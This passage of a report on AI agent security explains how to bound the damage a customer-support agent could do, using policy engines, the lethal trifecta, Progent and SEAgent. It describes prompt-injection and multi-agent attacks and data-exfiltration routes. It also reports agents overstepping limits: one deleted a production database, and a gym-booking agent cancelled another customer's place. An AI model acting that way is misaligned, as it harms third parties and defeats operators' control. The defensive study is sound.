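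Now suppose it removes the limit entirely. The saving is still $29,200, but each run can reach nearly $2 million more. The change would break even only if $p$ were below about one in five million. Showing that would take 15 million clean runs, or about 205 years of tickets.

So test results are still useful in worst-case design. They can justify raising the possible loss from a small amount to a somewhat larger one when the number of test runs needed is realistic, but they can't justify putting the whole account at risk.

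### How much access to grant

In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (May 2026), cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Until standards and test methods mature, the agencies say, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and should put containment and the ability to reverse actions ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, or whether the organisation could simplify or drop it.

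In one scenario, an agent sorts customer-support tickets and looks up accounts. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to the agent, uses access that nobody had rechecked since start-up, and moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

Anthropic argues that as agents take on work that used to require a person or a team, the loss from leaving them unused becomes large enough to favour deployment, provided that the operator can cap the damage. Internally, it grants agents far more access than the agencies would recommend for most organisations. Clinton's review starts with four questions: what untrusted content the agent reads, what it can do and on whose behalf, how much damage it could cause, and whether staff can see what it does. He holds that an agent that reads no untrusted content has almost no risk specific to agents. That seems too confident, because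 his own incident agent read no untrusted content when it surprised its operators.

OpenAI's paper for companies is somewhere in between. It distinguishes the *effective blast radius*, the harm still possible after all controls are applied, from the *maximum completed effect*, the most serious thing an agent can finish before an independent decision is required. If the support agent can refund up to $100 by itself and needs a manager's approval for more, the maximum completed effect of one refund call is $100. The paper recommends starting with a narrow purpose and widening access as companies gather evidence that the limits work. This evidence is sensible to use because it concerns the controls and can still apply after the model is replaced.

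| | Five Eyes agencies | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Low-risk and non-sensitive | Those where the operator can cap the damage | Those within a clear purpose, with independent checks on serious actions |
| Wide access | Never broad or unrestricted | Acceptable behind firm limits | Only after evidence that the limits work |
| Cost of caution | Containment comes before efficiency | A reason to deploy, and growing | Too much friction drives people to weaker tools |
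| Refunds by the support agent | Probably drafts only | Probably payment up to a cap | Probably payment up to a threshold, with approval above it |

The last row is an inference, since none of the three discusses this retailer. All three favour least privilege and gradual expansion, and none would rely on the model's good behaviour alone. They differ mainly over what makes a task suitable. The agencies would exclude a sensitive task even if the operator had good controls, whereas Anthropic would consider it once the controls made the possible damage acceptable. OpenAI focuses more on when someone or something other than the agent has to decide.

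Each position also has a difficulty. The agencies advise restricting agents to low-risk tasks, but they also recommend human approval and short-lived credentials for high-impact actions, which an agent limited to low-risk tasks should not be taking. They may intend these controls as a second line of defence, or they may expect organisations to ignore the restriction. OpenAI's checklist includes an independent check before an agent sends money, changes records or contacts customers. If every check needed a person, the support agent could do little alone. But OpenAI accepts a payment threshold as an enforced control in the same paper, so an automatic rule is probably enough for small refunds.

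Their interests also differ. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money when companies use agents. The agencies have to worry about defence and critical infrastructure, and they lose nothing when a retailer's tickets go unanswered. Letting a shop's agent issue capped refunds seems reasonable, even if the agencies would call the task sensitive. But their caution looks right for an agent that controls a water supply, because nobody can cap the damage at $100.

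Better records might settle some of this disagreement. Pan and colleagues point out that incident reports seldom include exposure, such as the number of tool calls or hours of work. Without that figure, nobody can turn a count of incidents into a rate. The account of PocketOS, for instance, describes one disastrous run but omits the number of similar runs that ended without trouble.

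## Working out the most damage an agent could do

Limiting the loss from each run works only if the retailer knows the largest loss a run could cause. This is the blast radius, the maximum loss $L(\tau)$ over $T(P)$, the set of all action sequences $\tau$ that the agent's permissions $P$ allow.

Nobody can check these sequences one at a time. Three tools give about 3.5 billion different sequences of 20 calls, before counting the amounts, recipients and wording that can go into each call. In practice, the retailer can start from the tools and work towards the outcomes:

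1. List the agent's tools and the credentials behind them, including any credential the agent could find elsewhere, as the one at PocketOS did.
2. Write down what each credential allows, whatever the tool's description says.
3. Add what the agent could do by combining these permissions, or by influencing another agent.
4. Put a price on each outcome.
5. Mark the outcomes that somebody could undo.
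6. Multiply the loss from one run by the number of runs that could go wrong before somebody notices and stops the agent.

For the support agent, the first two steps might give this:

| Tool | Description the model receives | What the credential allows |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Finds the customer's order | Reading every order, with names, addresses and phone numbers |
| Refund | Refunds an order | Paying any amount up to the balance, to any card |
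| Email | Writes to the customer | Sending any text to any address from the shop's own account |

The harness may give the agent less access than the credential allows, for example by sending the database only one fixed kind of query. The retailer can count the narrower access if the agent cannot get the credential itself. If the agent can also run commands on the machine that stores the keys, the right-hand column applies. Tools that another company hosts need rechecking because the host can change what a tool does after the customer has approved it, as Anthropic warned the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

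Estimating the damage from every outcome takes time, so it helps to sort the tools roughly first. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) grades tools by whether the action is reversible, whether outsiders see its effects, and whether it transfers anything of value. Reading and searching are low-risk, saving a draft is medium-risk, and sending, deleting, sharing or paying is high-risk. Borderline tools get the higher grade. In the paper's scoring, a high-risk tool counts four times as much as a medium-risk one, and a low-risk tool counts as zero.

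Scoring reads as zero understates the support agent's risk. Looking up any customer's order is a read, so it would score zero, but it is also the first step in a data leak. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their grades don't capture the danger of combining tools that are harmless on their own.

### What the refund tool puts at risk

With no limit on refund size, a single call can pay out the whole $2 million. If the payment system refused any refund above $100, the agent could still empty the account by evening by making 100 refund calls in each of the day's 200 runs.

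The cap becomes useful when the payment system also allows only one refund per ticket. The most the agent can then pay out is

$$200 \text{ tickets} \times 1 \text{ refund} \times \$100 = \$20{,}000 \text{ a day}.$$

This figure holds only if the payment system checks each ticket number against the ticket system, since the agent could otherwise make one up, and if no more than 200 tickets come in. But 200 is just the usual load. A fraudster can send in 1,000 tickets, and the agent can open tickets itself if any email to the shop's support address opens one. A limit on the day's total deals with both problems.

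| Rules the payment system enforces | Most the agent could pay out in a day |
|---|---|
| None | $2 million, in one call |
| $100 per refund | $2 million, in 20,000 calls |
| $100 per refund, one refund per ticket | $20,000 on 200 tickets, $100,000 on 1,000 |
| The same, with a daily total of $20,000 | $20,000 |

The last step is to ask how many days could pass before somebody stops the agent. After $d$ days,

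$$\text{loss} \le \min(\$2{,}000{,}000,\ \$20{,}000 \times d).$$

If a bookkeeper checks the refunds every week, the worst case is $140,000. If the retailer took 67 days, the average for insider incidents, it would be $1.34 million. After 100 days the account would be empty, and if the retailer tops it up automatically, the loss could exceed $2 million. The worst case should use the full amount because, although the retailer might recover some wrong refunds from honest customers, it can't count on recovering any from a fraudster.

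This makes detection time worth measuring. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They suggest tracking "attack surface minutes", the time for which a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. They also recommend circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without human confirmation. If the shop normally refunds $4,000 a day, a breaker at $6,000 would cut the worst day from $20,000 to $6,000. An agent that wrongly paid out $5,900 every day would never trip it, so somebody still has to review the refunds.

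### What the email tool puts at risk

None of these limits affects what the agent can send by email. Suppose the harness stops every run after 20 tool calls. A run could use 19 of them to look up other customers' orders and the last to email the results to a stranger. Over 200 tickets a day, that would expose 3,800 customers. If each exposed record costs the retailer $50 (an invented figure) in notices, support and claims, the worst day costs $190,000, more than nine times the figure for refunds. The total would be higher if the lookup tool accepted a search such as "all orders delivered on Monday", because one call could then return thousands of records.

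The $50 is an average, but worst-case planning has to account for the most harmful record. One of those orders may include the new address of someone hiding from a violent former partner.

Letting the agent email only the customer who opened the ticket protects other customers from emails it has no reason to send them, but a thief can open a ticket and become the permitted recipient. A person could approve each email before it goes out, but OpenAI points out, in an example with a very similar agent, that this doesn't undo the reading of sensitive records or stop them leaving by another permitted route.

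Limiting the lookup is better. Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend applying the user's own permissions when the system retrieves the data, before any of it reaches the model. If a person couldn't open a record in the normal app, an agent acting for them shouldn't be able to either. A support agent with this limit can look up only the orders of the customer who is logged in, so a run that goes wrong can show her only what she could already see. The retailer needs a real login for this, since anybody can type another customer's name into a ticket.

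### Why three tolerable permissions add up to theft

The email problem is one case of a common pattern. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that an agent should not have together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. He considers the combination dangerous because the operator's instructions and the customer's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model can't reliably tell which instructions it should follow.

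With any one of the three capabilities missing, the theft fails:

| The agent has | What an attacker's text could do |
|---|---|
| Private data and untrusted content | Make it read records it doesn't need, which then stay inside |
| Private data and a way to send it out | Nothing, because the text never reaches the agent, though the agent may still leak data by mistake |
| Untrusted content and a way to send data out | Make it send spam, but no secrets |
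| All three | Make it find private data and send it to the attacker |

A single tool can let an agent read untrusted text, read private data and send data out. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An agent using it could read public bug reports, which anybody can write, as well as private code, and could then publish what it found in a proposed change. Software companies have usually fixed such holes by blocking the route through which the agent could send data out.

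It is hard to account for every way an agent could send data out. An agent that loads an image from a web address can put stolen data in the address, and so can one that gives the user a link to click. Data can even leave through a network address the operator has approved. The refund tool can also leak data. There are 10,000 possible amounts from one cent to $100, so a refund to a thief's card can encode four digits, enough for most house numbers. Stealing a database this way would be slow, but the agent could reveal a single address.

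Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's idea, which it credits, into a rule for designers. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should not act autonomously and requires a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The third property is broader than Willison's, so a refund counts even if it carries no data. The rule allows an agent to switch from one pair of properties to another during a session. For example, it can browse the web and then open private files if it permanently loses the ability to communicate before opening them.

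The support agent has all three properties. It can't give up untrustworthy input, since its job is to read messages from strangers. Restricting lookups to the customer's own orders blocks access to much of the private data, but the refund account is still a sensitive system. That leaves the third property to restrict. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, the user confirms every booking and payment. The retailer's equivalent would be a clerk who confirms every refund.

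On a strict reading, a $100 cap on refunds doesn't satisfy the rule, because it limits the loss from a wrong refund without validating the refund. But Meta says the rule is meant to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and a wrong refund of $100 is not one of them. It seems reasonable to let the agent pay small refunds by itself and to apply the rule strictly to customer data.

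An agent can also satisfy the rule and still be able to do enormous damage. Another of Meta's examples is a coding agent that can change live systems and avoids untrustworthy input by reading only material from filtered sources. It passes because it has only two of the three properties, but it could still delete a production database by mistake. This happened at PocketOS, and the founder's account mentions no attacker. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges, and says that it supplements least privilege rather than replacing it.

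### Permissions that add up across several agents

Permissions can also combine when different agents hold them. The incident-response agent at Anthropic that used Slack to get a code fix from another agent is an example. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that a review of one agent's permissions at a time can miss this, and proposes counting the actions of every agent it can influence:

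$$\mathcal{E}(U) = \bigcup_{V} \mathcal{A}(V)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}(V)$ is the set of actions agent $V$ may take. The union covers agent $U$ and every agent $U$ can influence, directly or through others. An agent can influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages.

Suppose the retailer lets the support agent add notes to orders, and a second agent in the warehouse reads those notes and ships replacements. The support agent has no permission to ship anything, but it could cause a shipment by writing that the customer has moved and needs a new kettle sent to a different address. Someone reviewing the support agent alone would probably conclude that adding a note can't do any damage.

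Parisel also looks for agents that can influence whoever approves their requests. If a second agent decides on refunds above $100 based on the support agent's explanation, the support agent's effective limit may be the most the second agent can approve.

This method needs a cut-off, since in a large company nearly every agent can influence some other agent a little. Parisel therefore measures how far apart two actions are in the organisation:

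$$d = F \times 2^{-(2D+1)}$$

$D$ is the depth in the company's hierarchy of the smallest unit that contains both actions, and $F$ is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. In the paper's invented company, the smallest unit containing both Finance and Engineering is one level below the top. For two sensitive actions, one in Finance and one in Engineering, $d = 1.75 \times 1/8$, or about 0.22. Two actions in the same small office, three levels down, score 0.014. The method ignores links below a threshold the company chooses.

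Parisel calls this distance a "compositional blast radius", but it doesn't measure loss. The distance between two actions on the same resource is zero, even if one reads a database and the other deletes it. The threshold can also hide a dangerous link within one department, such as one between a support agent and an agent that approves refunds. The list of who can influence whom seems more useful to the retailer than the score. The method is also deliberately pessimistic, because it counts everything a reachable agent may do, even if the first agent couldn't cause it.

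### Harm without a broken rule

Listing outcomes by starting from attackers will miss harm that an agent causes when nobody is attacking it. In March 2026, Anthropic gave NIST three examples of such harm. In all three, the agent stays within its permissions and pursues the goal its user gave it.

In one example, a user tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user wants to delete only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either. If 900 emails came from the last month, 400 came from that person and 30 meet both conditions, the agent deletes 1,270 emails instead of 30. The agent's reading is arguably the more natural one, so better comprehension might not prevent this.

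Another agent has no access to email but can edit the calendar. It sends someone a message by writing it in the description of a one-to-one meeting. Permission to edit a calendar therefore also allows an agent to send short messages, which is not clear from the tool's name.

The third agent has no access to the personnel system, but it works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. It was allowed to read every document it used, so a review of each document's access rights would find nothing wrong.

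Anthropic argues that NIST's frameworks have no category for such failures because they assume either an outside attacker or a person who deliberately misuses the system. The US government's definition of a security incident, for example, refers to events "without lawful authority", but the user gave the calendar agent its authority. NIST's incident response guide gives seven examples, and each begins with an attacker.

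For the third step of the calculation, these cases suggest asking who reads what the agent can write, and what someone could infer from everything it can read. For example, the support agent's lookup tool might return only the orders of the customer it is helping, but still reveal that another person at the same address has a gift on the way.

### A gym booking in Australia

In August 2026, an Australian man named only as Andrew said he had asked his AI assistant to book his morning gym classes. According to Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, he was using the agent software OpenClaw, reportedly with one of Anthropic's Claude models. The agent found a way around the gym's booking restrictions and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew then asked whether it could move him up a waiting list. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the front and reported that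 he had moved from fourth to third.

The booking system had not checked that the person cancelling a place was the one who held it. Andrew told the agent to put the other customer back, and it replied that it couldn't. ASD (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, issued a notice the day after the national broadcaster reported the case. ASD called the behaviour specification gaming, meaning an agent achieves its stated objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intent.

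The evidence is thin. Andrew works for a company that sells AI products to other businesses, which made many readers doubt him, and the reports don't identify the exact model. The agency's notice cites the broadcaster's report and no investigation of its own, though Axios called the incident Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

If the account is right, the second step of the calculation would have failed. Andrew could list the credential, his own gym login, but had no way to know that it also let him cancel other people's places. Only the company behind the booking system could have found that out. The same problem applies to any agent that uses another company's website.

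The fifth step also looks harder now. This system let the agent remove a name from a list but not put it back, a limit that an operator might not expect. The agent described the cancellation as a test, so it did the harm just by checking whether the flaw was real. For each action, the retailer should find out exactly which command would reverse it and who can give that command.

### Routes nobody listed

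However careful the retailer is, it will never know that its list is complete. Let $K$ be the sequences of actions that its staff have thought of. These are only some of the sequences in $T(P)$, so

$$\max_{\tau \in K} L(\tau) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in T(P)} L(\tau).$$

If the prices are right, the figure from the list can be too low but never too high, and the retailer wants a figure that the loss can't exceed. More brainstorming brings the estimate closer to the true maximum, but nobody can tell how far below it the estimate still is. Parisel cites a classic result by Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman that even in conventional systems, it is generally difficult to decide whether somebody could eventually acquire a given right through a series of permitted changes.

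More capable models make this worse in practice because they can lead an agent into parts of $T(P)$ that nobody had considered. This happened when Anthropic upgraded its incident agent.

Default refusal, which Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults, protects against some harmful actions that the staff never thought of. A policy engine, software outside the model that checks each tool call against written rules, can block an export of the whole customer database even if no one foresaw it. Rittenhouse and Johnson call this the most critical architectural pattern for agent security. Iyer and Babu go further and hide a high-risk tool from the model until a trusted check has authorised its use, so an agent that only has to summarise an email never receives a tool for sending one.

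Refusing unlisted calls doesn't stop harmful sequences of permitted ones. The agents in Anthropic's three illustrations used only permitted actions. Iyer and Babu say their method doesn't prevent bad arguments to an authorised tool, or its misuse after authorisation. In the gym case, Andrew would presumably have put the booking site on any list of permitted sites, so a rule that checked only the site would have allowed the cancellation.

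Limits on totals work differently, because nobody has to list the ways an agent could reach them. If the payment system refuses to pay out more than $20,000 in a day, that limit holds for every sequence of calls, including ones nobody has imagined. To set such a limit, the retailer needs something it can count and a single point that all of it passes through. It can limit the number of dollars, emails and customer records this way, but not what the emails say. A limit of 200 records a day would prevent the theft of the whole database, but it would not stop the agent from leaking one address that puts somebody in danger.

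The retailer's final estimate should therefore show where each figure comes from. With all the limits above in place, it might look like this:

| Outcome | Worst day | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds | $20,000 | The payment system refuses to pay more |
| Other customers' orders disclosed | None through the lookup tool | The order system returns only the logged-in customer's orders |
| False promises by email | A promise to each of 200 customers that the shop may have to honour | The worst the staff could think of |
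| Actions by other agents that read its notes | Unknown | Nobody has a full list of those agents |

After a model swap, the retailer can keep the first two rows if the software behind them hasn't changed, but it should look again at the other two.

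## Checking tool calls and limiting credentials outside the model

The payment system could enforce the $100 limit on refunds itself, but it may have no setting for this, and it probably has no record of which order a ticket is about. Many operators therefore put a policy engine between the harness and the tools, where the model can't change the rules or skip the check.

### One refund call through a policy engine

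Suppose the cracked kettle is order 1184 and the model outputs a call to refund $45.

1. The harness passes the tool's name, the order number and the amount to the engine. It adds the ticket number, which it takes from the ticket system and not from the model.
2. The engine finds the rule for refunds and looks up the facts it needs, which are the order attached to this ticket and any earlier refund.
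3. The engine evaluates the rule and allows the call, refuses it, or holds it for a person.
4. If the engine allows the call, the payment system receives it. If it refuses, the model gets an error. If it holds the call, no money moves until a clerk decides.
5. The engine logs the call, the decision and the line of the rule that produced it.

In plain pseudocode, the rule might be:

```
refund(order, amount):
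    if order is not this ticket's order:   refuse
    if order already has a refund:         refuse
    if amount > $0 and amount <= $100:     allow
    if amount > $100:                      hold for a clerk
    otherwise:                             refuse
```

| Call | Decision |
|---|---|
| Refund $45 on order 1184 | Allow |
| The same call a second time | Refuse, because the order already has a refund |
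| Refund $450 on order 1184, with no earlier refund | Hold for a clerk |
| Refund $45 on order 2291, which belongs to someone else | Refuse |
| Refund −$45 on order 1184, with no earlier refund | Refuse, because no line allows it |

The last row shows why the rule ends with a refusal. A rule that only capped refunds at $100 would allow a negative refund, which a badly written payment system might treat as a charge to the customer's card.

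The decision depends on three things:

$$\text{decision} = f(\text{call},\ \text{rules},\ \text{recorded facts}).$$

This formula doesn't include the model, the temperature or the wording of the ticket. They affect which calls reach the engine, but identical calls get the same decision if the rules and facts are the same. If a new model generates calls for $450 on 21 tickets, the clerks get 21 requests to review. The log also shows how often the agent tried, so a jump in refusals after a model swap gives the retailer a useful early warning.

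The recorded facts have to be right. If the harness sends the same refund call twice within a few milliseconds, the engine could approve both because neither refund has been recorded yet. The engine can prevent this by checking for an earlier refund and recording the new one in a single step.

The rule also can't verify that the kettle was cracked, and it would allow a $100 payment for a $45 kettle until someone added a line about the purchase price.

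### Five places to cut access

The refund rule mostly limits the arguments of a call. The retailer can restrict access at four other points too.

| What to limit | Example | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tools the model can see | No refund tool on a ticket about delivery times | Misuse of the remaining tools |
| Whether the task needs this call | No second lookup when the ticket is about one order | A harmful call of a kind the task does need |
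| The arguments | At most $100, on this ticket's order | A wrong value within the limits |
| The data returned | An order record without the phone number | The model works out the missing fact from the rest |
| What a sub-agent receives | An email-drafting agent gets the order status and no refund tool | The sub-agent asks another agent for a refund |

Deciding what a task needs is the hardest of these, and it depends on who decides. Limiting which tools the agent can see is easier, but each call still needs to be checked. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, point out that a hidden tool still needs enforcement if the agent can call it.

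*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that shows why a tool call's arguments matter. The target was CaMeL, a system that fixes the order of tool calls before the agent reads anything untrusted. In the attack, a homeowner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. An attacker had added text to the message with a different ID. The agent called the right tools in the right order but gave the attacker access. A rule could have caught this only by comparing the ID with a trusted record. The refund rule works because it gets the correct order number from the ticket system.

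### Progent: rules that a model drafts and a solver checks

The support agent's job hardly changes, so a person can write its rules once. An office assistant might get a different request every few minutes, too often for a person to write new rules for each one, so *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to draft them.

Each Progent rule allows or forbids a tool call when its arguments meet certain conditions, such as a maximum amount or a list of recipients. Progent checks the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. The model drafts the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read any outside material.

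In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first draft allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to include summarizing recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the drafting model proposes adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the drafting model restricts posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, which might fool the drafting model into proposing a rule that allows the forwarding.

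Progent has to distinguish changes that add access from those that remove it. Let $A(P)$ be the set of calls that policy $P$ allows. A new policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

Progent can't compare two policies by listing every call, because an amount or a recipient can have endless values. Instead, it uses an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, to look for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If the refund limit falls from $100 to $80, no such call exists, and Progent applies the change automatically. If the limit rises to $120, a refund of $110 is such a call, so the change needs approval. A change that lowered the limit to $80 but allowed refunds on any order would also need approval, because it allows some new calls even though it blocks others.

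The set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink between approvals, whatever the agent reads. This holds even if the drafting model is wrong, as long as the approver notices bad requests.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used prompt injection benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Its agents work with simulated email, files, bank accounts, travel bookings and Slack messages. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the attack text sits where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as in the body of an email. Ordinary code, rather than another model, then checks whether the attack worked, for example by seeing whether money moved.

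With GPT-4o, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without a defence and 1.0% of the time with Progent. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Hand-written rules reduced the rate to zero.

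The solver contributed little to these figures, because the main tests simulated a careless user by approving every widening automatically. The improvement came from the quality of the model's drafts. Even without later updates, the first draft reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first draft and every widening, no attacks succeeded.

Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were widenings, but the support agent would still generate 36 approval requests a day if it had three updates per ticket and the same rate. The absolute benefit is also smaller with a model that resists attacks better. With Claude Sonnet 4, Progent reduced attack success from 6.8% to 0.5%. Shi and colleagues don't report how much delay Progent adds.

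Progent also assumes that the user is honest, which is a poor fit for the retailer because the support agent's requests come from customers, one of whom may be a thief. If a thief files a ticket requesting $2,000 on a different card, the drafting model would write the first policy from that request.

The retailer can add fixed rules that take priority over the drafts. The drafted policy still decides any call that the fixed rules neither allow nor forbid, so a fixed rule that allows refunds up to $100 would leave a $450 refund to the drafted policy. The retailer should instead write a rule that forbids refunds above $100.

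*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the more general criticism that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its policies and that people make mistakes when writing them. Progent also doesn't check the agent's replies, so it wouldn't stop the agent from promising a customer a free kettle.

### The confused deputy

An agent can make a valid tool call on behalf of someone who had no right to request it. Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler that was allowed to write to a protected directory so that it could record usage statistics. The same directory held billing records. A user told the compiler to save output under the name of the billing file, and it overwrote the records. The user couldn't have changed that file directly, but the compiler used its own authority to carry out the request. Hardy called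 such a program a confused deputy.

The support agent can easily become a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. A customer can't open a stranger's order, but if the agent's credential covers every order, she can ask the agent to open it for her. The order database receives a valid credential whether the agent looks up her order or the stranger's. Surapani and colleagues recommend tracking who gave the agent its authority separately from where the content behind each call came from, and using both records to decide whether to allow the call.

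The problem is worse when agents can send each other messages. Ji and colleagues set up a simulated home with a search agent from an outside supplier and a trusted agent that controlled the locks. The search agent had no access to the locks, but it had hidden instructions to request that the front door be unlocked before each search. It sent this request to all the other agents, and the lock agent opened the door. A search agent without hidden instructions could make the same request after reading a web page with an injected instruction.

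### SEAgent: rules about where information has been

A rule for the unlock tool alone might allow that call, since the lock agent is supposed to open doors. Ji and colleagues' defence, SEAgent, checks the steps that led to the call. It uses mandatory access control, in which central rules apply to every program and no program can override them.

During each task, SEAgent keeps a graph of the users, agents, tools and databases involved, with an arrow for each message, call or result. In the attack on the front door, the path runs from the search agent to the lock agent and then to the unlock tool.

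Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, and how sensitive the action is. Other labels show whether its results are trustworthy and whether they contain personal data. Agents are labelled by whether the operator trusts them, and databases by trustworthiness and privacy. One of the standard rules blocks the attack on the door by forbidding any path from an unverified agent to a tool above low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them.

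Rules can also trigger a prompt to the user, who can permanently allow the same pattern. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call, which is the opposite of Progent's default and goes against the principle of fail-safe defaults.

On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent and never against one with SEAgent. However, one of the rules behind this result blocks any write action of moderate or high sensitivity once the agent has read unverified outside material. If the support agent fetched its tickets with an email tool, this rule would block every refund.

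Ji and colleagues measured honest work on other benchmarks, so the zero on AgentDojo may hide many blocked tasks. These are their results on API-Bank, a set of tasks that use everyday tools:

| Tools per task | Correct calls without SEAgent | Correct calls with SEAgent | False alarms | Seconds per task without SEAgent | Seconds per task with SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 74.7% | 0% | 10.8 | 9.0 |
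| 2 | 79.3% | 71.3% | 0% | 10.4 | 11.2 |
| 3 or more | 63.4% | 67.9% | 5.1% | 15.5 | 12.8 |

SEAgent shouldn't make an agent better at choosing tools, so the gains in two of the rows are probably chance, and the loss in the other may be too. The policy checks add little delay, averaging 3 to 6 milliseconds in a separate test with several agents. SEAgent's memory component, which carries information from one request to the next, adds more. Turning it on increased the time for tasks with one tool from 1.8 to 5.8 seconds.

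The only two false alarms occurred when the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment. That would stop the false alarms, but it would also give attackers a way in, because anybody can edit Wikipedia.

### Limiting what comes back

Progent and SEAgent control whether a tool call can run, but by default they give the model the full result. That result may include data the agent doesn't need, such as a phone number in an order record.

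Millstone and colleagues at the data company Redpanda published a design in August 2026 that also filters results. They call it out-of-band policy enforcement because the checks happen outside the model's reasoning. The software can narrow a query before it reaches the database, then remove records, fields or pieces of text from the results. The data's owner limits what any agent may receive, and an agent's builder can only tighten that limit.

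The design also requires some calls to wait for a person's approval. An approval applies only to the exact call the approver saw, so the agent can't get approval for $150 and then pay out $450. If nobody answers in time, the system refuses the call. The published test checked that such calls wait, but not the approval process.

The test used four models and imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which companies use to track technical problems and support requests. It compared agents with no special instructions, agents with six data-handling rules in the prompt, and agents with both those rules and enforcement outside the model.

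| Share of runs | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Prompt and enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requested task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |

The prompt made the agents much less likely to repeat protected data, but they still read it almost as often. Having a second model review each reply didn't help much either. In a comparison using Claude Sonnet 4.6, 58.6% of the reviewed runs still failed, because the review came after the agent had read the data or made the change.

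Some of the tasks that the agents no longer fulfilled were tasks they shouldn't have completed. Of the 71 tasks, the rules were meant to deny ten and hold two for approval. Only five were meant to pass through unchanged, too few to show how often the system would obstruct ordinary work. The share of runs that the judging model rated both useful and safe rose from 22.0% to 58.9%.

Redpanda has an interest in these results because it runs a production version of the system, but Millstone and colleagues are open about the weak points. Their main estimate, which weights every scenario equally, is a 41.2-percentage-point reduction in failures, smaller than the raw gap in the table. They also found a fault in the imitation database that affected 116 runs, but excluding those runs lowers the estimate only to 40.5 points.

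Removing a value doesn't always keep it secret. In four runs, the agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the company's usual address format. In another run, the agent searched the hidden email field and reported how many records matched. It found two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". If the retailer hides customers' home addresses but lets the agent search by postcode, the agent could find out where someone lives in the same way.

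Filtering also requires a description of what each part of a tool's result means. Millstone and colleagues cite a count in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers declared the structure of their output. Somebody would have to write and maintain descriptions for the rest.

The three systems also differ in the information they return when they refuse an agent's call. Progent normally gives a reason, which helps the agent correct a mistaken call. Redpanda's software reports only that the call failed, so that an attacker learns less about the rules. Explaining a $100 refund limit is probably worthwhile, because an attacker could find the limit in a few tries anyway.

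### Giving the agent its own credentials

An agent that holds the key to the payment system can bypass a policy engine by sending requests directly to that system. The key should stay with the engine or with the software that connects the engine to the payment system.

The agent also needs its own identity. If it used a clerk's login, it would have all of her access, the log would show her name on every refund it issued, and the retailer couldn't suspend the agent without locking her out.

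AWS separates service, transaction and user identity. For the support agent, the service identity would show that the call came from the refund agent, the transaction identity would tie the call to one ticket, and the user identity would show which customer the agent was working for. The order database could then check whether that customer may see the order, which prevents the confused-deputy problem.

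A token can carry this information. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets one program access another on a user's behalf without the user's password. Two extensions are useful for agents:

- **Token exchange** lets the harness trade one token for another with a narrower purpose. It could present proof of the agent's identity and the customer's login, and receive a token that only the payment system accepts.
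- **Rich authorization requests** describe the permission in detail. An ordinary token might simply allow "refunds", whereas a detailed one could allow a refund of up to $45 on order 1184.

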